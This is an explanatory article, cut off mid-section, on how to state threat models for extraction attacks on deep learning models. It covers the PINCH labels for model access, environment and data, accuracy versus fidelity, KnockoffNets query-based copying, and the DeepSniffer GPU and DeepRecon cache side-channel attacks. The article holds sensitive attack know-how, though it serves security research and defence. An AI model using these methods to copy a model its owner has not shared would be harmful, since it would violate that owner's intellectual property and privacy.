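# Threat models for deep learning model extraction: model access, environment knowledge and auxiliary data

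## What model extraction is and what a threat model states

Model extraction, also known as model stealing, is an attack in which someone copies a machine learning model, or recovers details of how it is built, that the owner has not shared with them. Most current research on it concerns deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers that classify images, recognise speech or produce text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes extraction as an attack on the privacy of the model, separate from attacks on the privacy of the training data.

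The difficulty of extracting a model depends on the access and knowledge an adversary starts with. One adversary may only be able to upload photographs to a website and read the labels it returns, while another can measure the power consumption of the camera that runs the model. Security researchers describe these conditions in a threat model, a statement of what an adversary wants, knows and can do.

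### What there is to take

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *a*, multiplies it by a table of weights *A*, adds a list of biases *B* and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function *g*, so its output is *g*(*Aa* + *B*). A common choice for *g* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer of a classifier gives one score for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

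The architecture specifies how many layers this chain has, their types and widths, their order, and which non-linear functions they use. The parameters are the weights and biases. Training sets them by repeatedly running labelled examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce it. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses and the training algorithm does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The distinction between architecture and hyperparameters is loose. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) defines hyperparameters as whatever specifies the type of model that training produces, which would include much of the architecture.

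An extraction attack may aim at any of these, or at a working copy that need not share them. Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues (2022), in *PINCH*, call the result the stolen model and the original the target model. Many other papers call the copy a substitute model. Attackers extract models mostly to avoid the cost of developing their own. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, cite a Google model of 340 million parameters, small by today's standards, that required about $61,000 of hardware for each training run. They add that finding a good design often costs more than the final training.

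Owners make models accessible to outsiders in three main ways. The most familiar is an API, an interface through which customers send inputs and receive predictions while the model stays on the provider's servers. Customers usually pay per query, according to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. The prediction may be only a label or may include a confidence score for every class, a difference that matters a good deal to an adversary.

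Other models run on the customer's own device. According to *SoK*, a review of extraction from devices by Nayan, Guo and colleagues, this is because the model works offline and private data need not cross the network. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, give smart cameras, drones and autonomous vehicles as examples. No interface on such a device exposes the weights, but the model's owner may have no reason to trust the people who hold the hardware. A model can also run on a shared server where the adversary has a program on the same machine. In one attack that Hackett and colleagues implement, the adversary's program monitors the processor's cache, a small fast memory that both programs use, and infers from its contents which operations the target model is carrying out.

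### Two routes to a copy

An adversary who can only send inputs to the target can still train a copy on its outputs. The adversary gathers unlabelled examples, records the target's predictions on them and trains a new network on the resulting pairs. The target thus does the labelling, which is often an expensive part of building a model. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on a classifier of house-number photographs that was right on 97.36% of test images. With labels for only 250 images, their copy reached 95.82%, while an ordinary training method needed 4,000 labels to reach 94.25%. However, the adversary in this experiment already had all 73,257 of the target's training images, without their labels. Providers of language models now worry about the same kind of attack, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) connects the early attacks on prediction APIs to adversaries who collect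 a language model's outputs through many accounts.

For some models the outputs allow a shortcut, because the adversary can calculate the parameters and has no need to train anything. Logistic regression, a simple classifier with *d* weights *w* and one bias *β*, returns the confidence value

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

for an input *x*. Rearranged, this reads log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w·x* + *β*, which is a linear equation in the unknowns. Each query supplies one equation, so *d* + 1 random queries will almost always settle all *d* + 1 parameters. Tramèr and colleagues used this on Amazon's machine learning service, against models they had trained in their own accounts, and recovered an equivalent of one with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Deep networks resist the method far better. Jagielski and colleagues extended the idea to ReLU networks with two layers of weights, but their attack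 needs the raw scores as 64-bit numbers.

A side channel is information that leaks from the way a computation runs, such as its timing, memory traffic, power use or electromagnetic emissions. The adversary measures the hardware and may ignore the model's predictions. Convolution and pooling, two common types of layer, take different times and move different amounts of data, so a record of these quantities can reveal the order of the layers. Researchers have recovered architectures from graphics processors (GPUs) in this way. Weights are much harder to recover. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an ideal adversary who records power use with no measurement noise, and counted the recordings, or traces, needed for a copy about as accurate as the original. A simple eight-layer network took 5,000 traces and an eleven-layer one took 20,000, but 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. (Recovering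 the key of the standard AES cipher takes fewer than ten in the same setting.) With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million. They conclude that fully recovering exact weights under realistic conditions is still an open problem, while making an approximate copy is orders of magnitude easier.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

The usual three parts of a threat model come from the wider study of attacks on machine learning. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set them out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* for defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause a model to make mistakes. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) argues that the designer of an extraction attack has to settle the same three things first.

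The goal is what the adversary wants from the copy. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the API, or to sell a rival service, and needs a copy that performs the task well. An adversary doing reconnaissance wants to study the target to attack it later, for instance by finding inputs that fool it or working out whose records were in the training data. This requires a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original.

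Knowledge covers what the adversary has learned before the attack begins, such as the architecture, the source of the training data, or the make of processor. Capability covers what the adversary can do during the attack. For an attack through an API, the main limit is the query budget, the largest number of inputs the adversary may send. For an attack through a side channel, it is whether the adversary can run a program on the host or attach a probe to the device. Papers divide knowledge from capability differently. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) lists the detail of the target's outputs under knowledge, whereas Jagielski and colleagues group it with the query limit under model access. Checking that a threat model contains each item is therefore safer than relying on its headings.

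Without these statements, readers learn very little from a claim that an attack succeeded. For example, in 2019 Batina and colleagues recovered neural network weights from the physical emissions of a microprocessor. Jagielski and colleagues credited them with extracting networks of essentially arbitrary depth. Qaiss and colleagues, seven years later, list the same work among attacks that recover a small number of weights from shallow layers of small models. Both groups accept that the attack worked, but they disagree about what it worked on and how much of a network must be recovered to count as extraction.

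Security claims have the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. Suppose a company announces that its API resists extraction. If it names no query budget, it can dismiss every successful attack by saying that no real customer would send so many queries. A critic could also refute the claim by pointing out that someone could steal the server. The company could make its claim testable by stating that no adversary with 10,000 queries and label-only outputs can build a copy above a given accuracy.

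Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction explicitly defined a threat model. They had to infer the others from the experimental set-up. In some papers that did define a threat model, the experiments did not follow it.

### Accuracy and fidelity

The difference between a thief's goal and a spy's goal has a counterpart in measurement. Let *f* be the target model and *f̂* the stolen model, and take *N* test inputs *x*₁ to *x*_N with correct labels *y*₁ to *y*_N. The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 where the statement in brackets is true and for 0 where it is false. Oliynyk and colleagues give the two standard measures as

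$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big)$$

Accuracy measures how often the stolen model's predictions match the true labels, while fidelity measures how often they match the target model's predictions, including its mistakes. For example, a target model might classify ten photographs, each of a cat or a dog, and mislabel the ninth and tenth. Three possible stolen models would then score as follows.

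| Model | Wrong on photographs | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9 and 10 | 80% | |
| Stolen model A | 9 and 10 | 80% | 100% |
| Stolen model B | none | 100% | 80% |
| Stolen model C | 1 and 2 | 80% | 60% |

A thief would choose B, which is better than the target. A is the best choice for reconnaissance. C is the case to watch for in published results, because it has exactly the same accuracy as the target but disagrees with it on four photographs out of ten. Readers cannot distinguish A from C if a paper reports only accuracy.

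Fidelity also depends on the test inputs, so Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on data like the training data and on inputs drawn at random from everything the model accepts. Retraining can give an adversary a good classifier that is not a faithful copy of the target. Jagielski and colleagues gave an adversary the target's exact training set, a collection of small images of clothing, and trained copies from it. The copies agreed with the target on about 93.4% of ordinary test images but only about 60% of random inputs. Fixing the random starting weights and the order of the training examples raised agreement on test images only to 93.7%, because small irregularities in the GPU's arithmetic remained.

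The highest point on the scale is functional equivalence, which means 100% fidelity on every possible input. Functionally equivalent models can still have different weights. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so no number of queries can show which version the owner has. Jagielski and colleagues showed that testing whether two given networks are equivalent is NP-hard, that is, computationally prohibitive in general. They also showed that extracting some specially constructed networks requires a number of queries that grows exponentially with the networks' width. NIST's summary of this work incorrectly describes extracting a functionally equivalent model as NP-hard.

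Both formulas require a stolen model that makes predictions. When a side-channel attack recovers only an architecture, researchers use "fidelity" differently, to mean how closely the recovered layers match the true ones.

### Where the three questions come from

Tramèr and colleagues carried out the first model extraction attacks on commercial prediction services in 2016. Their adversary has query access and no prior knowledge of the parameters or the training data, and may or may not know the type of model. The detail of the API's output varies most in their experiments. When they removed the confidence values and left only labels, extraction remained possible but took up to 100 times as many queries.

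Jagielski and colleagues added a ranking of the adversary's goals, from task accuracy through fidelity to functional equivalence, and divided what the adversary knows and can access into three categories. Domain knowledge covers the task, including any suitable public datasets or pretrained models. Model access covers the number of queries and the form of the output, from a bare label to the raw score for every class. Deployment knowledge covers the target model's architecture, training procedure and training data, but not the hardware it runs on. The paper's own attacks go through an API and do not depend on the hardware.

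Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) used a simpler grid in *ML-DOCTOR* to compare four kinds of attack on the same models: three that seek information about the training data, and model stealing. One side of the grid is access to the target, which is either white-box (full information, including architecture and parameters) or black-box (queries only). The other is the adversary's auxiliary dataset, which may be part of the real training data, a shadow dataset from the same distribution, or nothing. They tested five of the six combinations, leaving out black-box access with no data because they considered a successful attack unlikely.

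Model stealing appears in only two cells of that grid, black-box access with partial data and black-box access with shadow data. An adversary with white-box access already has the parameters, so there is nothing to extract. The grid suits attacks on training data better than it suits extraction, and it has no category for an adversary who probes the circuit board, whose access falls between black-box and white-box.

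Hackett and colleagues adapted the scheme to extraction in PINCH, a software framework for running such attacks on many models and machines. They replaced white-box access with observed access, which requires only enough information about the target to infer its characteristics, and renamed black-box access hidden. They cut the data levels from three to two by dropping the shadow dataset. And they added the environment, the hardware and software on which the target runs, because a side-channel attack may work on one make of processor and fail on another. The scheme leaves out the adversary's goal and the query budget, so a complete threat model has to give those separately. What remains is three questions with two answers each, which makes eight combinations:

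- Is the target model observed (M_o) or hidden (M_h)?
- Does the adversary have partial knowledge of the environment (S_p) or none (S_n)?
- Does the adversary hold part of the target's dataset (D_p), or have no information about it (D_n)?

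## Deciding whether the target model is observed or hidden

Model access describes how the adversary gets information about the target. Hackett and colleagues define hidden access (M_h) as access through API calls alone, where the adversary sends an input and reads the model's output. Their typical case is a paid prediction service. Under observed access (M_o), the adversary has "sufficient" information about the target's architecture or parameters to infer its characteristics. Their examples are side channels and bus snooping, which means recording the traffic between the components of a computer. They explain in a footnote that they chose the word "sufficient" because some attacks succeed with only a small part of the information about a model. For example, an adversary who wants to know the order of the layers doesn't need the weights.

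### White-box, grey-box and black-box

These labels do not exactly match the older terms white-box and black-box. A white-box adversary knows everything about the target, which Liu and colleagues suggest could result from a data breach or from extracting the model from a mobile app. Observed access is much broader, covering both that adversary and someone who can see only how long each layer takes to run.

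Hidden access is close to black-box access, but researchers disagree about what a black-box adversary knows. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, defines black-box stealing as copying a model without any knowledge of its weights, architecture or training data. Liu and colleagues observe that most black-box research assumes the adversary knows the architecture. The term is also vague about what the target returns. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, found it applied both to services that return only a label and to services that return detailed mathematical explanations of every prediction. They recommend stating separately what the adversary knows about the model and what the interface discloses.

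Grey-box is a loose name for anything in between, and it has no single equivalent in the PINCH scheme.

| Term | What the adversary has | Place in the PINCH scheme |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The architecture and all parameters | Observed, with nothing left to extract |
| Grey-box | Some of this information; usage varies | Observed if the attack reads it from a leak; hidden if the adversary knew it beforehand and only sends queries |
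| Black-box | Queries and outputs, with or without the architecture | Hidden |

### What the observed label refers to

DeepSniffer, an attack that infers a network's layers from GPU activity, is an awkward case for the definition of observed access. Hackett and colleagues label it observed (M_o), although the architecture is what the attack tries to find. The label makes sense only if M_o refers to a channel that leaks the architecture, because an adversary who already knew the architecture would not need the attack.

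There is a good case for using the label to describe the adversary's channel, because owners need to know which defences are relevant. A limit on API queries, for example, does not stop an adversary who reads the processor's cache. The label separates this adversary from one who queries the API, even when both begin with no knowledge of the model and have the same goal.

The usage also has drawbacks. Nobody knows whether information is "sufficient" until the attack has been tried. Suppose an adversary records a camera's power consumption and recovers nothing from it. Under a strict reading of the definition, this adversary never had observed access, so no attack under observed access could ever fail. Researchers should fix a threat model before the experiment, so it is safer to call access observed whenever the attack relies on a leak, however little the leak reveals. The label is also very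 broad, covering both an adversary who can count the layers and one who can measure every multiplication. A usable threat model therefore has to name the channel and the quantity measured, for instance "M_o, through cache contents, from a program on the same machine".

It must also be clear which model the label describes. Hackett and colleagues include an inversion attack, which reconstructs a typical training image for each class, and label it hidden. But they describe the adversary as calculating backwards through the target's parameters, which requires having them. Liu and colleagues class the same attack as white-box for that reason. The two accounts are compatible if the adversary first steals a copy through the API and then inverts that copy, because the adversary has full access to the copy even though the original stays hidden.

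### What a hidden model returns

Two adversaries with hidden access can receive very different amounts of information, depending on the model's outputs, which Oliynyk and colleagues divide into labels, probabilities, and explanations or gradients. For example, a bank might approve loans with a logistic regression on two inputs, income and debt. The model's score is *w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × debt + *β*, and the bank approves anyone whose score is above zero. The adversary does not know that *w*₁ = 2, *w*₂ = −1 and *β* = −1. They submit one customer with an income of 3 and a debt of 4, whose score is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1.

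| What the bank returns | Answer for this customer | What the adversary learns |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Approved | 3*w*₁ + 4*w*₂ + *β* > 0 |
| Probability | 0.731 | 3*w*₁ + 4*w*₂ + *β* = 1 |
| Counterfactual | Refused just beyond income 2.6, debt 4.2 | A point on the boundary, and *w*₁ = −2*w*₂ |
| Gradient of the score | (2, −1) | *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = −1 |

The label rules out some combinations of weights but leaves infinitely many. The probability gives one exact equation of the kind used against Amazon's service, and three such equations would normally determine all three unknowns. A counterfactual explanation is the most similar customer who would have received the other decision. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction from the original customer to the counterfactual gives the ratio of the weights. The gradient is the rate at which the score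 changes with each input, and for this model those rates are the weights. If the bank returns both the gradient and the probability, the adversary can also calculate that *β* = −1 and has the whole model after one query.

A deep network is harder to extract because its gradient changes from one region of inputs to the next, but gradients still help a great deal. Oksuz and colleagues report an analysis by Milli and colleagues of a ReLU network with *d* inputs and *h* hidden units. Under certain independence assumptions, an adversary needs on the order of *h* log *h* gradient queries, or at least on the order of *dh* label queries. For a 784-pixel image and 100 hidden units, ignoring constant factors, that is a few hundred gradient queries or 78,400 label queries. In an experiment on handwritten digits, producing a copy with 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries or 1,000 label queries.

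A target model is still hidden if the service returns gradients but not parameters. Oksuz and colleagues point out that calling such a service "black-box" understates how much it reveals, while calling it "white-box" wrongly implies that the adversary can read the parameters.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

A fair test compares the same adversary with and without the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues write the difference as

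$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

where *M* is a measure of success such as fidelity, *A* is the attack, *o* the prediction, *e* the explanation, *K* the adversary's other knowledge and *Q* the query budget. Many studies change the query strategy at the same time as they add the explanation, so their results do not isolate Δ.

*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful recent test. It analyses Autolycus, an attack on classifiers of tabular data, part by part. Autolycus uses two common explanation tools, SHAP and LIME. SHAP gives every input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. LIME fits a simple model around the input and also reports the range, or bin, that each feature value falls into. The attack uses their outputs to decide which feature to change in its next query, and to what value.

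Across six datasets and five types of classifier, choosing features by their reported importance was no better overall than choosing them at random. Using the edges of LIME's bins raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points on data with continuous features. However, LIME by default places those edges at the quartiles of a background dataset, so they reveal nothing specific to the model, and an adversary with similar data can calculate nearly the same edges. Magara and colleagues built an attack that calculates the edges this way, chooses queries better, and uses no explanations. On continuous features, its fidelity was 16.3 points higher than that of Autolycus without bin edges and 7.0 points higher than that of Autolycus with them.

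A bank that withholds LIME's bin edges would therefore gain little protection from this adversary. The finding does not apply to gradients, which depend on the target's weights. Magara and colleagues limit their conclusion to default LIME and SHAP settings on tabular classifiers. Their adversary also has data from the right domain, receives probabilities, and knows which type of model to train.

An adversary may still obtain explanations after they are removed from the interface. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that derive an explanation from ordinary predictions, and others that use reports leaked from another customer. An adversary who receives precise probabilities can estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time, although this takes 785 queries for a 784-pixel image.

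There is less evidence for deep image classifiers than the general belief in explanations would suggest. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers in their review into 24 combinations of data, output and architecture, and more than half of the combinations with explanations had no papers.

### KnockoffNets

The standard attack under hidden access is KnockoffNets, which has three steps. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz designed it in *Knockoff Nets* (2018) for an adversary who does not know the target's architecture, its training data or what its output classes mean. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

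1. **Choose the inputs.** The adversary takes a large public collection of images, such as the 1.2 million in ImageNet, and draws from it at random. An adaptive version learns during the attack which categories of image are worth sending. It favours those on which the target answers confidently, those that draw out a variety of classes, and those on which the copy still disagrees with the target.
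2. **Collect the answers.** The adversary sends each image to the target and stores the probabilities it returns. A classifier of birds has to divide its probability among species of bird even when it receives a photograph of a chair, and the way it does so carries information about the model.
3. **Train the copy.** The adversary starts from a network that somebody has already trained on ImageNet, and adjusts it until its probabilities resemble the stored ones. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy, −Σ *y*ₖ log *ŷ*ₖ, where *y*ₖ is the target's probability for class *k* and *ŷ*ₖ is the copy's.

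Orekondy and colleagues tried this on a classifier of 200 bird species with an accuracy of 76.5%. Their copy reached 68.0% after 60,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, although only 1% of the species appear among ImageNet's categories. The adaptive version reached 69.7%. They also spent $30 on queries to copy a commercial service that describes faces, and their copies reached 76% to 82% of its accuracy. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack on five targets in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* and recovered 75% to 97% of each target's accuracy.

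Those results depend on receiving the full list of probabilities. Orekondy and colleagues also trained copies on reduced outputs from a classifier of 256 kinds of object. With labels alone, the copy kept 76% to 84% of the accuracy it had with full probabilities. It kept 91% with the two highest probabilities and 96% with the top five. It kept 99% when the target rounded every probability to two decimal places, so such rounding is almost useless as a defence against this attack.

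Atli and colleagues found much larger losses from returning only labels, at least on some targets.

| Target's task | Classes | Target's accuracy | Copy from probabilities | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech) | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
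| Retina scans | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

They attribute the pattern to the number of classes, since a single label omits more when there are many alternatives. The two tasks with the most classes do show the largest losses, but the copy of the ten-class model lost 17.5 points while the copy of the 43-class model lost less than one, so the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation. On the task with 256 kinds of object, their copy trained on labels alone reached 61% of the accuracy of the one trained on probabilities, well below the range Orekondy and colleagues reported for the same attack on the same dataset. An owner considering returning only labels as a defence would have to measure the effect on their own model.

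### The architecture the adversary is assumed to know

Even with hidden access, the attacker often knows the target's architecture. The PINCH definition mentions attacks that assume a known architecture, and Liu and colleagues make that assumption for their stealing attack. Magara and colleagues describe their target as a black box but train the copy in the target's model family, arguing that an adversary could identify the family while training.

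KnockoffNets shows how easily a threat model can come to assume that the adversary knows the target's architecture. In principle the adversary does not know it, but in most of Orekondy and colleagues' experiments the target and the copy were both ResNet-34, a common 34-layer image network, and both started from ImageNet training. In the version that Hackett and colleagues describe, the adversary trains an untrained network with the same architecture as the target. They mention this under the auxiliary dataset, where few readers would look for it. Both adversaries are labelled M_h, but the one Hackett and colleagues describe knows considerably more than the original.

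It is not clear how much knowing the target's architecture helps an attacker. Orekondy and colleagues found that ResNet-34 and the older VGG-16 copied each other about as well as they copied themselves, and that larger networks generally made better copies. Atli and colleagues saw accuracy fall moderately, from 94.8% to 90.1%, when VGG-16 copied a ResNet-34 classifier of traffic signs. When the target was a five-layer network built specially for traffic signs, with 91.5% accuracy, the ResNet-34 copy reached only 54.5% and the VGG-16 copy 56.2%. The experiment cannot show whether the mismatch in architecture caused this larger loss, because the five-layer network was also trained from scratch, while the other target and every copy were pre-trained on ImageNet. The shared pre-training may have mattered more than the shared design. Few papers report enough to check this, as only seven of the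 47 that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed state whether the target was pre-trained.

A threat model should therefore describe the adversary's knowledge of the architecture on a separate line. This line should state whether the adversary knows the exact architecture, only its family, or nothing, and how they found out. The experiment should match this description. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend using a different architecture for the copy when the adversary does not know the target's. Reporting what both networks were pre-trained on would remove the ambiguity in Atli and colleagues' result. A complete entry might read: "M_h; output: five highest probabilities; architecture: known from the provider's documentation; target and copy: ResNet-34, both pre-trained on ImageNet."

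### The query budget

The query budget is a capability, so M_h does not imply a particular number of queries. Hackett and colleagues assume that the target has no rate limit, and Atli and colleagues allow unlimited queries.

The omission matters because attacks under the same label differ greatly in cost. Orekondy and colleagues quoted prices of $1 to $2 per thousand queries, so their 60,000 images would cost $60 to $120. One attack listed by Oksuz and colleagues, which generates its own images and reads gradients, reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries. A comparable attack without gradients needed 20 million queries, which would cost $20,000 to $40,000 at the same prices.

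Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs, which may be lower. They advise counting any queries the adversary uses to check the copy. It also helps to state whether the adversary can see earlier answers before choosing later inputs, since the adaptive version of KnockoffNets requires this. For a side-channel attack, the corresponding limit is the number of recordings.

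### Choosing the label

The choice depends on what the attack reads:

1. Name the target model and list everything the attack reads from it.
2. If the list contains only outputs that the model returned for the adversary's own inputs, the access is hidden. Record the form of the output, including any explanation.
3. If the list contains anything else, the access is observed. Name the channel and the quantity it reveals, and record the outputs as well if the attack uses them.
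4. In both cases, record separately what the adversary already knew about the architecture, and put limits on queries or recordings under capability.

The first case is a company that uploads its own data to a cloud service, which trains a model and sells access to its predictions. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes services that choose the training settings and do not disclose them, even to the customer whose data they used. If the company tries to recover the model from its predictions, the target model is hidden, even though the company supplied every training example. Its knowledge of the training data is relevant to the question about auxiliary data.

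In the second case, an adversary buys a smart camera whose manufacturer has published the model's architecture. They show the camera pictures and record the labels. Access is hidden because the adversary sees only the model's outputs, even though they hold the hardware and know the architecture. Access becomes observed once they attach a probe and use the camera's power consumption to estimate the weights.

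The third case is harder to classify. An adversary in another country sends photographs to an API and times each reply, because deeper networks tend to take longer. If the attack uses these times to estimate the number of layers, the access is observed, because timing is a side channel and not part of the model's output. This holds even though the adversary has no access beyond the API, which on its own suggests M_h. Reducing the API's output to a single label would not stop the adversary from timing the replies.

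## Deciding what the adversary knows about the deployment environment

An adversary can time an API's replies to estimate a model's number of layers, but the times are hard to interpret without some knowledge of the machine. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a deep network on a fast GPU or a shallow one on a slow CPU. The environment question covers what the adversary knows about the machine and its software. Hackett and colleagues include the GPU, the CPU and the deep learning framework, which is the software library (usually PyTorch or TensorFlow) that turns the description of a network into running code.

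An adversary with partial knowledge (S_p) knows something about at least one of these, directly or indirectly. Even knowing that the CPU is from Intel rather than AMD counts as partial knowledge. An adversary with no knowledge (S_n) has no information about the environment or does not need any.

### Two adversaries under one label

The definition of S_n covers two adversaries whom an owner should treat differently. KnockoffNets sends images to an API and trains on the answers, so it works equally well whatever hardware the provider uses. Hackett and colleagues label it S_n because the API hides the hardware and the attack doesn't require knowledge of it. Someone who records the emissions of a sealed device without knowing which chip is inside also has no knowledge of the environment, but their attack depends heavily on that knowledge.

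Keeping the hardware secret does not hinder KnockoffNets, but it may stop an attacker who has the sealed device. A successful KnockoffNets test under S_n also provides no evidence about side-channel attacks under S_n. Writing "S_n, not needed" or "S_n, needed but missing" makes clear whether the attack requires the knowledge that the adversary lacks.

The PINCH scheme also has no label for full knowledge. Qaiss and colleagues observe that most work on physical side channels assumes an adversary who knows the software or hardware implementation in full. PINCH labels this adversary S_p, the same as one who knows only the make of the processor.

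### How DeepSniffer reads a GPU

A GPU runs a network as a long series of kernels, small programs that each do part of the calculation. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, designed DeepSniffer for an adversary who holds a device and probes the link between its CPU and GPU and the bus between the GPU and its memory. The adversary sees the timing, sizes and addresses of the transfers but not their contents, so encrypting the data does not stop the attack. These records show how long each kernel ran, how much it read and wrote, and which earlier kernels produced the data it read.

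Matching kernels to layers is difficult. A single convolution can become more than ten kernels, because Nvidia's software chooses among seven ways of computing it while the network runs. A typical network produces between 65 and 1,500 kernels, and kernels from different layers can look alike. When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel by itself, they got about 30% wrong.

Hu and colleagues improved on this with a method from speech recognition, which uses the surrounding words to identify an unclear one. A recurrent neural network takes the whole sequence of kernels and returns the most probable sequence of layers. It learns, for example, that a fully connected layer rarely comes straight after a convolution. To train and validate the network, they generated 8,500 random networks and recorded the kernels of each.

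The addresses then show how the layers connect, since a layer that reads data an earlier layer wrote is using that layer's output as its input. The volumes give the sizes. For example, if a ReLU layer writes 3,211,264 bytes for one image and each value takes four bytes, its output has 802,816 values. That could be 64 channels of 112 × 112 pixels or 16 channels of 224 × 224, so the adversary may end up with several candidate architectures.

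In tests on an Nvidia K40 GPU, Hu and colleagues recovered the sequence of layers with an error rate of 2.0% for VGG16, 4.0% for ResNet-34 and 13.2% for the more complex NASNet. They took their measurements with nvprof, Nvidia's profiling tool, as a stand-in for a probe on the bus. An attacker would need physical access to the hardware to use a probe, but permission to run software on it to use a profiler.

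Hu and colleagues state that their adversary needs no information about the software that implements the model. However, they collected their training and test records with the same framework and profiler, and later explain that an adversary can learn how layers become kernels "under the same execution environment". The adversary therefore needs a suitable environment to practise on, even without a description of the target's environment. Hackett and colleagues are right to label the attack S_p.

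### A score of −28.76

Hackett and colleagues ran DeepSniffer against the same architectures in both frameworks.

| Target | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.64 | −28.76 |
| ResNet50 | 0.57 | −6.96 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.41 | −3.76 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.13 | −10.56 |

They call these scores fidelity, but a share of correctly identified layers cannot be negative. The likely explanation is the error rate that Hu and colleagues use. For a true series of layers *z* and a predicted series *ẑ*, it is

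$$\text{Error rate} = \frac{ED(\hat z, z)}{|z|}$$

where |*z*| is the number of layers in the true series and *ED* is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one series into the other. The error rate has no upper limit. Suppose the true network has four layers and the attack predicts twelve. Correcting the prediction takes at least eight deletions, so the error rate is at least 8/4 = 2. If fidelity is one minus the error rate, the score is −1 or lower.

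Hackett and colleagues do not give their formula, but this one fits their results. A score of −28.76 would mean an error rate of 29.76, which is only possible if the predicted network is about thirty times as long as the real one. They did find that TensorFlow launched many kernels that PyTorch did not, which led DeepSniffer to predict far too many layers.

DeepSniffer was trained on PyTorch records, and Hackett and colleagues say it would need training on other frameworks before it could handle them. The table therefore shows what happens when an adversary prepares for the wrong environment. We cannot conclude from it that TensorFlow protects a model, because it does not show how much an adversary who had prepared for TensorFlow could recover.

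Changing the GPU worsened the results less. The best result was 0.71 on a GTX 970 and 0.78 on a GTX 1080, both for DenseNet161, and 0.71 on a Tesla V100, for ResNet18. Results followed similar patterns across architectures on the two GTX cards. Hackett and colleagues attribute the differences between GPUs to each one's optimisations and numerical precision, which change how long kernels run and how much data they read and write.

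Newer architectures were a bigger obstacle on all three GPUs. Where the attack recovered anything, scores for ConvNeXt and RegNet models were between 0.12 and 0.20. DeepSniffer recognises seven types of layer, all common in older image networks. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 use GELU instead of ReLU, and the transformer adds other operations outside these seven types. Hu and colleagues say that their method can be extended to other layers, so a new design may not protect a model for long.

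### How DeepRecon reads a CPU cache

In *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) assume that an adversary using DeepRecon can run an ordinary program on the target's machine, with no need for a probe or profiler. The adversary's program and the target's program must use the same copy of the framework. This is common because operating systems normally keep one copy of a shared library in memory for all programs. In their example, an adversary persuades someone to install a browser extension, which then monitors the neural network in that person's antivirus software.

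In this technique, called Flush+Reload, the adversary's program removes selected framework functions from the CPU's cache, waits, and then times how long each takes to reload. A fast load means another program has used the function in the meantime. Hong and colleagues watched functions for eight operations, including convolution, ReLU, pooling and the merging of two branches.

The counts and their order then identify the network. ResNet50 has 53 convolutions, 49 ReLUs and 16 merges. By observing single predictions, the attack measured averages of 54.7, 48.9 and 15.9. Pooling layers mark the boundaries between blocks, and the number of convolutions in a block shows which kind of block it is. Alternatively, the adversary can train a classifier on the counts of known networks. The best classifiers that Hong and colleagues trained identified all 13 of their architectures.

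The attack cannot recover weights, because the framework calls the same functions whatever the weights' values. It sends no queries, although an adversary could use the recovered architecture in a later attack that does. It can also work when the network runs on a GPU, because it monitors framework functions that run on the CPU.

Hong and colleagues also state that the host machine does not affect these counts, so an adversary can train the classifier on a different machine, but they tested only one laptop processor. Hackett and colleagues repeated the attack on four Intel processors, using ten networks from five families, and measured how often it identified the right family.

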